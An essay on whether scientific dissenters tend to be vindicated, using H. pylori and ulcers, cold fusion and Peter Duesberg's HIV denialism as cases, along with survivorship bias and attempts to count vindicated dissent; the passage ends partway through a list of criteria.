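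The experiment showed that the bacterium could infect a healthy stomach and inflame it. It had only one subject, but the biopsies before and after make coincidence an unlikely explanation. The objection that the bacteria merely moved into damaged tissue no longer held for gastritis, but it remained possible for ulcers because Marshall never developed one. In his 1985 paper, he claimed only to have attempted to satisfy Koch's test for gastritis. Some later accounts wrongly state that he had ulcers. Discover used the headline *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD* (Kao, 2000), published in an American Medical Association journal, states that Marshall documented the formation and cure of his own stomach ulcers.

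An accident in a Texas laboratory in the 1970s was in some ways more informative. Researchers were measuring volunteers' stomach acid through tubes when more than half of the group developed gastritis and stopped making much acid. In hindsight, the tubes or some other contamination in the laboratory had probably spread *H. pylori* among them. More than fifteen years later the volunteers still had the infection, but few had developed an ulcer. So Marshall probably would not have developed one even if he had stayed infected for years.

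### The antibiotic trials

If the bacterium caused ulcers, killing it should stop them from coming back. Between 1985 and 1987 Marshall, Warren and seven colleagues tested this on 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned each patient to eight weeks of cimetidine or bismuth, an old stomach remedy that also kills the bacterium. Each patient also received the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. Bismuth and tinidazole together cleared the infection most often, in 20 of 27 patients.

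After ten weeks, the ulcer had healed in 92% of the patients who no longer had the bacterium and 61% of those who still did. Over the following year, ulcers returned in 21% of the first group and 84% of the second. Among patients examined again after seven years, 3% of those without the bacterium had an active ulcer, compared with 20% of those with it.

These figures were striking but not conclusive. They compare patients by whether the bacteria had gone, not by the treatment they were assigned, so the patients who cleared the infection might also have been the ones whose stomachs healed easily. Bismuth might also have protected the stomach lining directly. The patients weren't truly blind to their treatment, because bismuth darkens the stools.

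Better trials followed. In Houston, David Graham and his colleagues gave some patients ranitidine alone and others ranitidine with bismuth and two antibiotics. The 47 patients whose ulcers healed on ranitidine alone were all still infected, and 95% of them relapsed within two years. An Austrian trial published in 1993 left out the bismuth. Thagard gives its relapse rates as 85% for patients on ranitidine alone and 2% for those who also took two antibiotics. This result ruled out bismuth as the explanation. The drugs differed between trials, but all the treatments that prevented relapse killed the bacterium.

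In February 1994 the NIH convened a panel of fourteen experts, none of whom had publicly taken a side. Twenty-two speakers presented evidence for and against. The panel concluded that ulcer patients with the infection should take antibiotics, and it called the drop in relapses the strongest evidence that the bacterium caused ulcers. There was less evidence for gastric ulcers than for duodenal ones, but it supported the same conclusion.

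A few specialists remained unconvinced. John Graham, who was not involved in the Houston trial, argued in *The Lancet* in 1995 that the bacterium might be only an opportunist, since nobody had produced an ulcer with it as Koch's test required. Thagard replies that this standard is too strict. Doctors have long accepted that microbes cause typhoid fever and leprosy without being able to reproduce the human illnesses properly in animals, and removing a suspected cause is as much an experiment as introducing it. Researchers later met Graham's demand by producing ulcers in infected Mongolian gerbils. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

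### What was left of the acid theory

About half of all people carry *H. pylori*, and most of them never get an ulcer. Aspirin and other anti-inflammatory painkillers cause many of the ulcers that the bacterium does not, including about 35% of gastric ulcers, according to Thagard's figures.

Acid also plays a part in ulcers. In an interview with Walker, in *The Discovery of The Bacterium Behind 5% of All Cancers*, Marshall said he thinks white blood cells weaken the stomach lining's barrier against acid when they push between its cells to reach the bacteria, and the acid then makes the hole. People with duodenal ulcers tend to produce more acid than most, though usually within the normal range. Acid's role explains why acid-reducing drugs had healed ulcers so reliably without curing the disease. These drugs also make antibiotics more effective. In a Dutch trial, bismuth and two antibiotics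 cured 83% of patients, and adding an acid-reducing drug raised that to 98%.

Infection alone also does not explain why ulcers became so common in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and then declined. *The possible causes of the pandemic of peptic ulcer*, in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, suggests that a more potent strain of the bacterium may have coincided with the spread of smoking, but calls even that explanation inadequate.

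None of this greatly diminishes Marshall and Warren's achievement. Specialists opposed their claim that a bacterium was a major cause of ulcers but now accept it.

### Were they ostracized?

*The Lancet* published Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's work twice, each time about five months after they submitted it, and the *Medical Journal of Australia* promptly printed two more papers in 1985. HMP Global Learning Network's *Nobel Laureate Barry Marshall, MD, Headlines DDW Session H Pylori* wrongly reports that no journal would accept their papers.

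Other researchers also took up the work quickly. By September 1983, nine months before the full study appeared, a British group had grown the bacterium from one of its own patients. Teams in several countries confirmed the link with ulcers within a year or so, and by 1989 well over 100 papers had been published. Australia's national medical research council helped pay for the 1985 trial, as did drug companies including Pfizer. Marshall began a partnership with the American company Procter & Gamble in 1985, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist*, and moved to a research post at the University of Virginia the next year. The makers of Tagamet and Zantac stood to lose a great deal of money, but Thagard reports that they put up no resistance.

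The story that Marshall's ideas were dismissed has some basis. In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its annual meeting but rejected Marshall's report. The Lasker Foundation, which gave Marshall a major medical award in 1995, quotes his recollection that reviewers had ranked the report among the worst of the year. Martin Blaser, an American infectious disease specialist who heard Marshall speak in Brussels in 1983, thought "This guy is a madman." David Forman, a British cancer researcher, called Marshall's ideas a "totally crazy hypothesis".

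But Blaser became a leading researcher on the bacterium, and Forman, who had thought the hypothesis worth refuting, was later persuaded that the infection was a major factor in stomach cancer as well as ulcers. Both spent years testing Marshall's idea, which people who ostracize a colleague don't usually do. Marshall did meet scorn, mostly from gastroenterologists, the specialists in the digestive system. Microbiologists were friendlier from the start because they weren't committed to the theory that acid caused ulcers.

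### Whether the delay was reasonable

Atwood blames the delay on missing tools. Nobody could have studied the bacterium properly before doctors had flexible endoscopes and microbiologists had learned to grow such difficult organisms, and both developments came only shortly before Warren's discovery. He also points out that the acid theory rested on data as well as habit. On this view, the medical profession changed its mind about as fast as the evidence appeared.

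Thagard tells the story differently, but his account mostly supports Atwood's on the timing. He thinks scientists accept whichever set of beliefs best fits everything else they accept. Gastroenterologists had a theory that explained ulcers and drugs that healed them, so a bacterial cause fitted badly with what they knew. Marshall had only begun training in the field in 1981 and had much less to give up. Scientists quickly accepted that bacteria lived in the stomach, because anyone with a microscope could check it, but they accepted that the bacteria caused ulcers only after the trials.

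Thagard also calls the evidence of the mid-1980s "meager". He reports that even gastroenterologists who were interested in the idea resented how hard it was pushed at conferences before anyone had done careful experiments. J. Thomas Lamont, an American gastroenterologist who doubted it at first, told the Lasker Foundation that he would have dropped an organism that also turned up in most people without ulcers. Marshall was convinced by 1983, before any controlled trial. He was right, but the evidence did not yet justify his certainty, and it was reasonable for colleagues to wait for the trials.

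Researchers seem to have moved at a sensible speed. The first large trial appeared in 1988, the Austrian team addressed the bismuth objection in 1993, and the NIH panel met in 1994.

Practising doctors in the United States were much slower. *Delayed Gratification* (Tanenbaum, 2005) cites a study by Munnangi and Sonnenberg which found that only about 1% of doctors were treating the infection with antibiotics around 1990. In 1995, a year after the NIH statement, doctors treated only 5% of ulcers with antibiotics and still treated about 75% mainly with acid-reducing drugs. Munnangi and Sonnenberg thought most European doctors were using antibiotics by then, and Australians had started earlier.

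About 19 out of 20 patients with duodenal ulcers had the infection, so 5% was far too low, though doctors had some good reasons for caution. The NIH panel had told them to test for the infection before treating it, and the most accurate test required an endoscopy. Antibiotics can have serious side effects, and the older drugs were safe and worked while patients took them. Part of the trouble was probably commercial, because many doctors got their news about treatments from drug companies, and no company owned the cheap generic antibiotics that cured ulcers. The CDC, the American public health agency, eventually ran a campaign to tell doctors and patients what researchers already knew.

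Atwood overstates his case when he says nobody can seriously blame dogma or stodginess for holding back medicine in cases like this. His own article contains the best counterexample. In 1958 John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town, decided that an infection caused ulcers and began treating them with a mix of antibiotics. He later claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. The following year he asked the Greek health minister for a trial in a state hospital, with 50 patients on his pills and 50 on the usual treatment. The authorities refused, and in 1968 a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas.

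That account comes from sympathetic biographers, but even Atwood thinks Lykoudis suffered an injustice. He adds that Lykoudis never saw or grew the bacterium, and Lykoudis's notes did not record how each patient fared. Lykoudis's evidence was mostly testimonials, which sellers of worthless remedies also have. The Greek authorities had good reason not to approve his pills on such weak evidence, but it did not justify refusing him the trial.

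## Dissenters who turned out to be wrong

Some dissenters who proved wrong began from a much stronger position than Lykoudis, a small-town doctor with few records to support his theory. In 1989 two experienced chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of water, and several other laboratories soon seemed to confirm it. Peter Duesberg, who argued from 1987 that HIV does not cause AIDS, was a leading authority on the family of viruses that includes HIV.

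### What Fleischmann and Pons measured

Nuclear fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases millions of times more energy than a chemical reaction. It powers the sun, at temperatures of millions of degrees. On 23 March 1989, Fleischmann, of the University of Southampton, and Pons, of the University of Utah, told a press conference that they had achieved fusion at room temperature.

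Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, from June 1989, describes the apparatus as a small cell of heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, a form with a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. A current between a platinum wire and a 10-centimetre palladium rod split the water, and the palladium absorbed the deuterium, as chemists knew it would. Fleischmann and Pons thought that nuclei crowded into the metal might come close enough to fuse.

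Fleischmann and Pons reported more than 10 watts of heat per cubic centimetre of palladium, on top of the power they supplied, for over 120 hours. One morning they found the rod melted and part of the apparatus destroyed. Their colleague Cheves Walling said that even burning all the hydrogen a full rod could hold would release less heat than that, so a chemical explanation seemed impossible. They also reported two products of fusion, neutrons and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

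Their most dramatic claim, that the cell gave out four times the power they put in, was weaker. They had calculated the output in three ways, and only one gave such high figures. Nathan Lewis, a chemist at Caltech, found that this method assumed the cell ran at 0.5 volts, which he thought was about six times too low.

### The missing neutrons

The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), written at the request of the US Department of Energy, explains how far the Utah claims departed from known physics. Atomic nuclei repel each other because they are all positively charged, and two nuclei must come within about 0.00001 nanometres to fuse. Deuterium nuclei in palladium sit about 0.17 nanometres apart, further than the 0.074 nanometres in a molecule of deuterium gas. Quantum mechanics allows nuclei to pass through the barrier created by their repulsion occasionally, but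 in deuterium gas as heavy as the sun this would produce about one fusion a year. The reported results needed a rate at least 10⁴⁰ times higher.

Physicists might have been wrong about how often nuclei fuse in a metal. But they had also studied what fusion produces for over forty years. About half the time, two deuterium nuclei make helium-3 and a neutron, and about half the time they make tritium and a proton. Roughly once in ten million fusions they make helium-4 and a gamma ray. The average energy released is about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so 10 watts of heat would require:

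10 joules per second ÷ (6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per fusion) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ fusions per second

Half of these fusion reactions should release a neutron, giving about 8 × 10¹² neutrons per second from each cubic centimetre of palladium. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 10,000, nearly a billion times too few.

Even the evidence for the 10,000 neutrons soon proved unreliable. Fleischmann and Pons had inferred the neutrons from gamma rays, but a group at MIT showed that the gamma-ray signal had the wrong shape and intensity. In May, Fleischmann and Pons said that they no longer trusted those measurements, though Pons still defended the heat results.

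Defenders of cold fusion suggested that nearly all the fusions were making helium-4, and that the metal absorbed the energy as heat before any radiation could escape. This explanation required two unknown effects, one to make the nuclei fuse at room temperature and another to change what they produced. It also meant the cells should have contained helium. By the time of the panel's report, laboratories had examined several electrodes, and no laboratory had reported finding helium.

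### Early confirmations and failed replications

The first attempts to repeat the experiment were encouraging. Two groups at Texas A&M University reported 10% to 25% more heat than the energy they put in, and Robert Huggins's group at Stanford also found extra heat. All three groups found it with heavy water but not with ordinary water, as expected if deuterium was fusing. Laboratories as far apart as India and Argentina reported neutrons. At Brigham Young University, Steven Jones had found a few neutrons but no heat in a similar cell. His result implied far too little fusion to be a source of energy, but it would still have been an important discovery.

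Then the confirmations began to fail. A team at Georgia Tech withdrew its report of neutrons after discovering that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. Lewis's group tested various cells and found neither heat nor radiation. It also showed that experimenters could fool themselves by putting the thermometer in the wrong place or not stirring the liquid. A team from Yale and Brookhaven National Laboratory looked for Jones's neutrons with a very sensitive detector and found that any fusion must be at least ten times slower than he had reported.

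Some of the extra heat may have come from a mistaken assumption about the gases. Splitting water takes energy, and in an open cell this energy leaves with the escaping deuterium and oxygen. Experimenters therefore used this formula:

extra heat = measured heat + (1.53 volts × current) − power in

A cell that runs at 5 volts and 1 amp takes in 5 watts, of which 1.53 watts should leave with the gases. But if a fifth of the gases recombine inside the cell, they give back about 0.3 watts, which appears in the formula as extra heat equal to 6% of the input power. If all of them recombine, the apparent extra heat is 31%. Most of the claimed effects were small enough for this error to matter, and most experimenters who deliberately recombined all the gases in closed cells found no extra heat. But recombination does not easily explain why some groups saw heat only with heavy water, and the panel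 could not explain a few reports of sudden large bursts.

The panel listed 18 groups with published or submitted results. Five of them, including the Utah group, had found extra heat, and 13 had not. Unpublished reports brought the totals to 16 groups that saw extra heat in at least some cells and 26 that saw none. The 16 groups could not reliably repeat the effect, and when they sent complete cells or materials to other laboratories, those laboratories usually found nothing. On its visits, the panel never saw a working cell that anyone claimed was producing extra heat at the time.

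Negative results can also mislead, as Palmer's thousand stomach samples did. Defenders of cold fusion said the unsuccessful groups had used the wrong palladium or had not waited long enough. The panel found no such pattern, since the successful groups had used many kinds of palladium and some had seen heat within hours. The missing neutrons were a stronger objection than the failed replications, because they were evidence against fusion even in the cells that seemed to work.

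### The official reviews and the 2019 re-examination

In November 1989 the panel concluded that the evidence for cold fusion was not persuasive. It opposed any special research programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments. It also acknowledged that it could not disprove every claim. A separate review of the Utah work by four American and Canadian scientists found some evidence of extra heat but no proof that fusion had caused it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*.

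Fifteen years later, supporters persuaded the government to review cold fusion again. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarizes the opinions of 18 reviewers. They were about evenly split on whether the cells produced extra power, but two-thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions found it inconclusive, and only one was convinced. Most noted that experimenters still could not repeat the effect reliably and that it had not grown in more than ten years. Nearly all thought funding agencies should consider good individual proposals.

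Google then funded the kind of investigation that cold fusion's defenders had wanted. It involved several universities and laboratories and cost about $10 million, according to *Google funds cold fusion research*. The team, led by the chemical engineer Curtis Berlinguette, suspected that scientists had dismissed the subject too early, but reported finding no evidence of the effect in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019).

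The team did not claim to have disproved cold fusion. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion* explains that some earlier experimenters had seen heat only when the palladium held an extremely high proportion of hydrogen, a condition that is hard to maintain long enough for reliable measurements. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the team's later work has justified its interest in how hydrogen behaves inside palladium. That is a good reason to have funded the research, but it does not vindicate Fleischmann and Pons, who claimed to have found a source of energy.

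### How cold fusion looked in its first year

In April 1989 it was reasonable to wonder whether the cold fusion experimenters were right. Europhysics News' *Electro-Chemical Induced Fusion* (1989) described a discovery suggesting that "our conventional wisdom has a big hole in it", but included a complaint that physicists had learned of it from the newspapers. An outsider would have known that the experimenters were respectable, that the experiment was simple, and that good universities were reporting similar results. On those facts, cold fusion looked more impressive than Marshall and Warren's bacterium had after its first few months.

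Anyone who could do the neutron calculation had reason to be much more doubtful. The sensible view in April was probably that the cells might be producing unexplained heat but fusion was very unlikely to be the cause. By June most attempts to repeat the work had failed, and Fleischmann and Pons no longer had confidence in the neutron measurements. The official panel had reported by November. Belief in cold fusion was therefore reasonable for only a few weeks, and only for people who didn't know much nuclear physics.

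### Duesberg's case against HIV

Duesberg was a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1970 he and Peter Vogt found the first known cancer-causing gene, in a chicken virus. Like HIV, that virus is a retrovirus, which copies its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1986. According to Discover's *AIDS "Dissident" Seeks Redemption ... and a Cure for Cancer*, he said that none of his applications for public research money had been turned down in 23 years.

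Robert Gallo, one of the scientists who linked HIV to AIDS, praised Duesberg's "rare critical sense" in 1984, according to Duesberg's New York Times obituary, reprinted in adamfoxie's *Pioneered Work on AIDS, Shock His Peers* (2026). By then Duesberg had begun to argue that genes like the one he had discovered do not cause cancer.

In March 1987 he published a long article in the journal *Cancer Research*. Its conclusion, which *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* quotes, was that the virus "is not sufficient to cause AIDS" and that nobody had shown it to be necessary. He developed his arguments there and in a short piece in *Science* the next year. The main ones were these:

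- HIV was active in only a tiny fraction of the white blood cells it supposedly destroyed, perhaps one in ten thousand, and the body could easily replace that many.
- People became ill years after infection, when they already had antibodies to the virus. With most viruses, antibodies are a sign that the body has won.
- Retroviruses do not usually kill the cells they infect, which is why some of them can cause cancer.
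- AIDS in the United States had stayed largely among gay men and people who injected drugs, whereas a new infection should have spread more widely.

Peter Duesberg came to believe that HIV was harmless and that the causes of AIDS were recreational drugs, malnutrition and AZT, the first drug used against the virus.

Some of Duesberg's criticism was good. David Sanders, a virologist who was a graduate student at Berkeley at the time, says in the obituary that Duesberg correctly pointed out how little scientists understood about how HIV caused disease. But geologists had made a similar complaint about continental drift. Not knowing how a cause works is a reason for caution, but other evidence can still show that it is the cause.

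### The evidence that answered him

People who caught HIV from blood were the best test of Peter Duesberg's theory that drugs, not HIV, cause AIDS, because many of them had never used recreational drugs. By 1984, American investigators had traced AIDS cases in transfusion patients with no other known risk to donors from the groups most affected by the disease. Tests later showed that many of these donors carried the virus. HIV spreads through blood and sex, not casual contact, which also explains why the early epidemic was concentrated in a few groups.

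Duesberg accepted that people with haemophilia offered a fair test. Their blood does not clot properly, so they treated themselves with clotting factor made from the blood of thousands of donors, and some batches contained HIV. He argued that the foreign protein in the factor, not the virus, was damaging their immune systems.

Sarah Darby and her colleagues tested whether HIV or the protein in clotting factor was to blame by following every known haemophiliac in the United Kingdom, in a study published in *Nature* in 1995. Before the epidemic, about 8 in every 1,000 men with severe haemophilia died each year. The rate stayed at 8 among those without HIV, even though they used clotting factor too, but had reached 81 by 1991–92 among those with HIV. Men with mild or moderate haemophilia generally need much less clotting factor, so their death rate should have been much lower if the protein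 had been to blame, but those with HIV were dying at about the same rate, 85 per 1,000.

Drug trials gave evidence against the claim that HIV was harmless. In July 1987, four months after Duesberg's article, doctors published the first placebo-controlled trial of AZT. Nineteen of the 137 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. AZT blocks an enzyme that HIV needs to copy itself, so it should not have helped if the virus was harmless. In another trial, AZT cut the rate at which mothers passed HIV to their babies from about 25% to 8%.

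AZT alone was not a lasting treatment. A large European trial later found that starting AZT early did not help healthy people with HIV live longer, and Duesberg's supporters emphasized this result. But in the mid-1990s doctors began combining several drugs, which suppressed the virus much more effectively, and deaths from AIDS in rich countries fell sharply.

Scientists took longer to answer his argument about the small number of infected cells. In 1993 researchers found far more of the virus in the lymph nodes than in the blood, where most people had looked. In 1995 two groups gave patients new drugs and measured how quickly the virus disappeared from their blood. They concluded that the body was making and clearing huge numbers of virus particles every day, even during the years when patients seemed well.

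### How Duesberg's claim looked in its first year

An outsider reading Duesberg in the spring of 1987 would have seen a distinguished specialist raising questions about his own subject that other specialists could not fully answer. In April 1988 eight leading AIDS researchers attended a meeting in Washington about his claims. *Good Scientists, Bad Science*, by Marcia Barinaga, quotes another participant, the biologist Harry Rubin, as saying that the organizers had called it "to lynch Peter Duesberg".

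But the transfusion cases were already public, and by July so was the AZT trial. Duesberg had no comparable evidence for any other cause. He had found gaps in the case for HIV, but a careful reader could accept that most of them were real and still think HIV was very probably the cause. The case for cold fusion was strongest in the first few weeks and then failed under testing. Duesberg's claim was weak from the start as an explanation of the disease, but his reputation and the unanswered questions made it seem stronger.

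He never changed his mind, and the dispute went on for decades. His supporters collected signatures from scientists who wanted the evidence reappraised, though *HIV Denial in the Internet Era* notes that many signatories had no qualifications in virology, epidemiology or even basic biology. In 2014 the journal *Frontiers in Public Health* published a sympathetic review of their arguments. According to the journal's *Retraction* notice (2019), complaints arrived within days. The journal relabelled the article as opinion and published replies, then withdrew it in 2019.

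### The deaths in South Africa

In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, said that AZT was dangerous and that his government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. His government restricted the use of nevirapine, a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, although the country could get it free. It also obstructed grants from the Global Fund, an international body that pays for treatment. According to Duesberg's obituary, critics considered his advice to Mbeki instrumental in these policies.

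Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, estimated how many people died as a result. They compared the treatment South Africa provided between 2000 and 2005 with what they thought it could have provided:

lives lost in a year = AIDS deaths × (share who could have had treatment − share who had it)

About 320,000 people died of AIDS in South Africa in 2005. The country was treating 23% of those who needed it, and Chigwedere and colleagues thought it could have reached 50%. Multiplying the deaths by the 27-point difference gives 86,400 lives that treatment could have saved. The same method gives 5,400 for 2000, when drugs were expensive and they thought only 5% was feasible. The total for 2000 to 2005 is about 334,000 lives, or 2.2 million years of life at an average of 6.7 extra years for each treated patient. They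 also estimated that 35,000 babies caught HIV because their mothers did not receive nevirapine, for a loss of another 1.6 million years of life.

The estimate depends heavily on how much treatment was feasible. It falls to about 227,000 lives if South Africa could have reached only 40% by 2005, and rises to 503,000 if it could have reached 70%, roughly what neighbouring Namibia achieved. It also treats the whole shortfall as the government's fault, though a shortage of clinics or staff might have caused some of it. Chigwedere and colleagues allowed for this partly by assuming less treatment than Namibia and Botswana managed.

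Nicoli Nattrass reached a similar figure by instead comparing South Africa with the Western Cape, a province that had defied the national policy. She estimated that providing drugs at the Western Cape's rate across the whole country would have prevented 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007, according to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*. The two estimates cover different years, but together they strongly suggest that the deaths numbered in the hundreds of thousands. Nobody can calculate how many of these deaths would have happened without Duesberg, since Mbeki had other advisers and made the decisions himself.

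### Brilliant scientists with odd beliefs

Duesberg was not unusual in being both brilliant and badly wrong. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen keeps a list called *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists*. It covers scientific beliefs since 1900 that most of a scientist's contemporaries thought completely misguided and that never caught on. He leaves out ideas that later proved true, as well as borderline cases such as the physicist Freeman Dyson, who distrusted climate models but agreed that humans were warming the planet.

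Nielsen's examples include Alan Turing, Brian Josephson and Kary Mullis. Turing, a founder of computer science, took telepathy seriously. Spencer Greenberg, who has written about similar cases, quotes him calling the statistical evidence for it "overwhelming". But Turing mentioned it only in passing, and researchers had not yet tested telepathy as thoroughly as they have since. Josephson, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, has written several papers on parapsychology. In a 2004 lecture, *Pathological Disbelief*, he argued that scientists reject some phenomena that are almost certainly real, and he lists cold fusion among his subjects. Mullis denied that HIV causes AIDS. He won a Nobel Prize for inventing a method of copying DNA, which doctors now use to measure HIV in the blood.

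*Never too smart to be very wrong*, a longer list on the personal blog Enfascination, includes people who held out against a new consensus. The astronomer Fred Hoyle never accepted the Big Bang, and Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, rejected the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The list also includes Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, for his claims about vitamin C.

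Many of these people were writing outside their own fields, which may explain some of the errors. Cold fusion partly fits this pattern. Fleischmann and Pons were experts in electrochemistry, not in detecting radiation, and their neutron results were discredited within weeks, while reviewers were still arguing about the heat results fifteen years later. But Duesberg and Fisher were writing within their own fields, Duesberg about retroviruses and Fisher about statistical evidence.

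These lists show that brilliant scientists can make serious mistakes, but not whether they do so less often than ordinary scientists, because the lists include only people who were wrong. A comparison would also need a list of brilliant scientists whose unpopular ideas were right, and the same lists for ordinary scientists. Nielsen suggests that a willingness to entertain strange ideas may be good for science on balance, even if these ideas were wrong.

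### Why most failed dissent leaves no history

Other scientists had claimed fusion in palladium before Fleischmann and Pons did in 1989. In 1926 the German chemists Fritz Paneth and Kurt Peters reported that the metal was turning hydrogen into helium. They later realized that the helium had come from the air, and withdrew the claim. In 1927 the Swedish scientist John Tandberg applied for a patent on a way of making helium and energy with palladium electrodes, which the patent office eventually refused. Few people would have heard of either episode if the 1989 claim had not led scientists to look for precedents.

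Most wrong claims disappear in similar ways. The scientist or a colleague notices the mistake before publication. If a journal publishes the claim, other scientists may decide that refuting it isn't worth months of work, so it gets neither support nor a published rebuttal. Enfascination gives up on cataloguing fringe theories because there are too many to list.

Ignored claims are much more likely to be remembered if they turn out to be right, because historians look for the forerunners of every important discovery but have little reason to look for those of a mistake unless someone makes it again. Their searches made Ida Noddack's suggestion about splitting the nucleus famous, and are the reason accounts of ulcers mention Bizzozero's dogs.

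The failed dissenters that histories do record are therefore unusual. Cold fusion would have supplied almost limitless energy, and American laboratories spent tens of millions of dollars testing it. Duesberg was famous, and his ideas contributed to a public disaster. Unknown scientists with the same results or arguments would probably have attracted little notice.

Selective recording of failures distorts any comparison between successful and failed dissenters. In the imaginary field described earlier, 40 dissenters were right and 3,960 were wrong. Suppose that 30 of the 40 (75%) held good university posts, as did 396 of the failures (10%). A good post then has a likelihood ratio of 7.5. But suppose historians wrote about only 50 of the failures, and 40 of those (80%) held good posts, because prominent people attract attention. A reader comparing the recorded cases would get a ratio of about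 0.94 (75% / 80%) and wrongly conclude that holding a good post doesn't help predict whether a dissenter is right.

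## Attempts to count how often dissent is vindicated

A fair count would start with every dissenter in a field, including the forgotten ones, and follow each until the dispute was over. Nobody seems to have done this for any field. Some authors have collected only successes. Others have guessed at the total number of dissenters, or counted something easier to count, such as medical treatments that proved useless in later trials. The published rates range from about 1% to nearly 90%, mostly because they measure different things.

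### Lists that contain only successes

The engineer William Beaty keeps an online list of scientists whose colleagues mocked them and later had to agree with them. He writes that at least 99% of revolutionary announcements from the fringes of science are bogus, but that nobody should dismiss the rest without looking. His 99% figure is an impression, since he lists no failures.

In 2017, as the list was going viral, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander checked its first ten entries in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He gave two entries full marks. Astronomers ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about plasma, the electrically charged gas found throughout space, for thirty years before most of those ideas proved correct. For decades, geologists scorned J Harlen Bretz for saying that an enormous flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington State.

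Two more entries got half a point. In 1935 the astronomer Arthur Eddington attacked Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar's work on what later became the theory of black holes, but Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli quietly took Chandrasekhar's side, and the Royal Society elected him in 1944. Scientists had long treated reports of stones falling from the sky as peasant superstition, but they accepted Ernst Chladni's work on meteorites within about ten years.

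The other six got nothing. Svante Arrhenius's examiners disliked his thesis on electrically charged atoms, but Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading chemist, travelled to Uppsala to try to recruit him. Alexander found no sign that anyone had called John Logie Baird a swindler when he demonstrated television, and the audience seems to have been amazed. Robert Bakker had learned from his professor at Yale that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. Alexander also couldn't find the two decades of bitter opposition supposedly faced by Christian Doppler, who explained why the pitch of a sound changes when its source is moving. For the last two entries, the inventors of the transistor and the discoverers of DNA's structure, Beaty himself had written "not ridiculed", as their superiors had only told them to drop the work.

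That makes three points out of ten, and Alexander concluded that only a third of the entries fitted the story. He estimated that the period of doubt usually lasted about ten years, and very rarely as long as thirty.

The audit is rough. Alexander worked partly from Wikipedia and short online biographies, which can leave out quarrels such as the mathematician Joseph Petzval's attack on Doppler's principle before the Vienna Academy of Sciences in 1852. Bakker's zero also seems harsh, because someone in a minority can still be dissenting from a consensus. The sample is also very small. Even if Alexander had drawn the ten names at random from the list instead of taking them from the top, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 65%.

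Beaty replied to the post, and Alexander answered him. But correcting individual entries could not produce a success rate for dissenters, because the list includes no failures. Even if all ten stories had been accurate, they came from a collection Beaty made by looking for such stories.

The same problem affects a more careful study of prizewinners, *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009). Campanario searched the autobiographies, lectures and interviews of Nobel science laureates for accounts of resistance to their prizewinning work. He found 19 laureates whose discoveries other scientists had doubted or neglected, and 24 who had trouble with journal editors or referees.

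Some of these people had contradicted what their colleagues believed. Thomas Cech found that RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, could act as an enzyme. All three referees who read one of his papers for *Nature* objected to terms such as "catalysis". In 1980 the US National Institutes of Health turned down Mario Capecchi's plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because the reviewers thought new DNA had almost no chance of finding the matching sequence in a cell's own DNA. By 1984 he had good evidence that it could, and the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice.

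Other rejections had nothing to do with a consensus. In 1937 *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's paper on how cells release energy because it already had enough letters to fill its pages for seven or eight weeks. A biochemical journal rejected Arne Tiselius's paper because it had too much physics in it. After he published it elsewhere, many scientists asked him for copies. Leading journals reject most of the papers they receive, so many future laureates would have had a paper rejected even if nobody had resisted their ideas.

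Campanario's figures give no rate of vindication because everyone in his sample had been vindicated. They also don't show what share of great discoveries met resistance. His 19 laureates were less than 4% of the more than 500 people who had won a science Nobel by the time he wrote, but he could count only those who had left an account that he happened to find. The 19 are therefore at best a minimum for the number of laureates who met resistance. He says that the sample was not systematic and that the results don't apply to laureates in general.

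One of his cases also shows why a count should list claims rather than people. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected a paper by Kary Mullis on the work that won him the prize, but he was wrong about HIV, so a list of people would have to count him as both a success and a failure.

### How often whole fields go wrong

Alexander had tried an estimate with a denominator three years earlier, in Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?*. He wanted to know how likely it was that climate scientists were nearly all wrong about global warming, and thought the answer should start from how often entire fields had gone badly wrong before. To count as a failure, a case had to meet four conditions:

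- It happened after 1900.
- The mistaken theory was one of the fundamental ideas of a whole field.
- Scientists stubbornly refused to listen to a well-known correct alternative, which a large group of people, mostly outside the scientific establishment, supported for roughly the right reasons.
- Everyone now agrees that the scientists were wrong.

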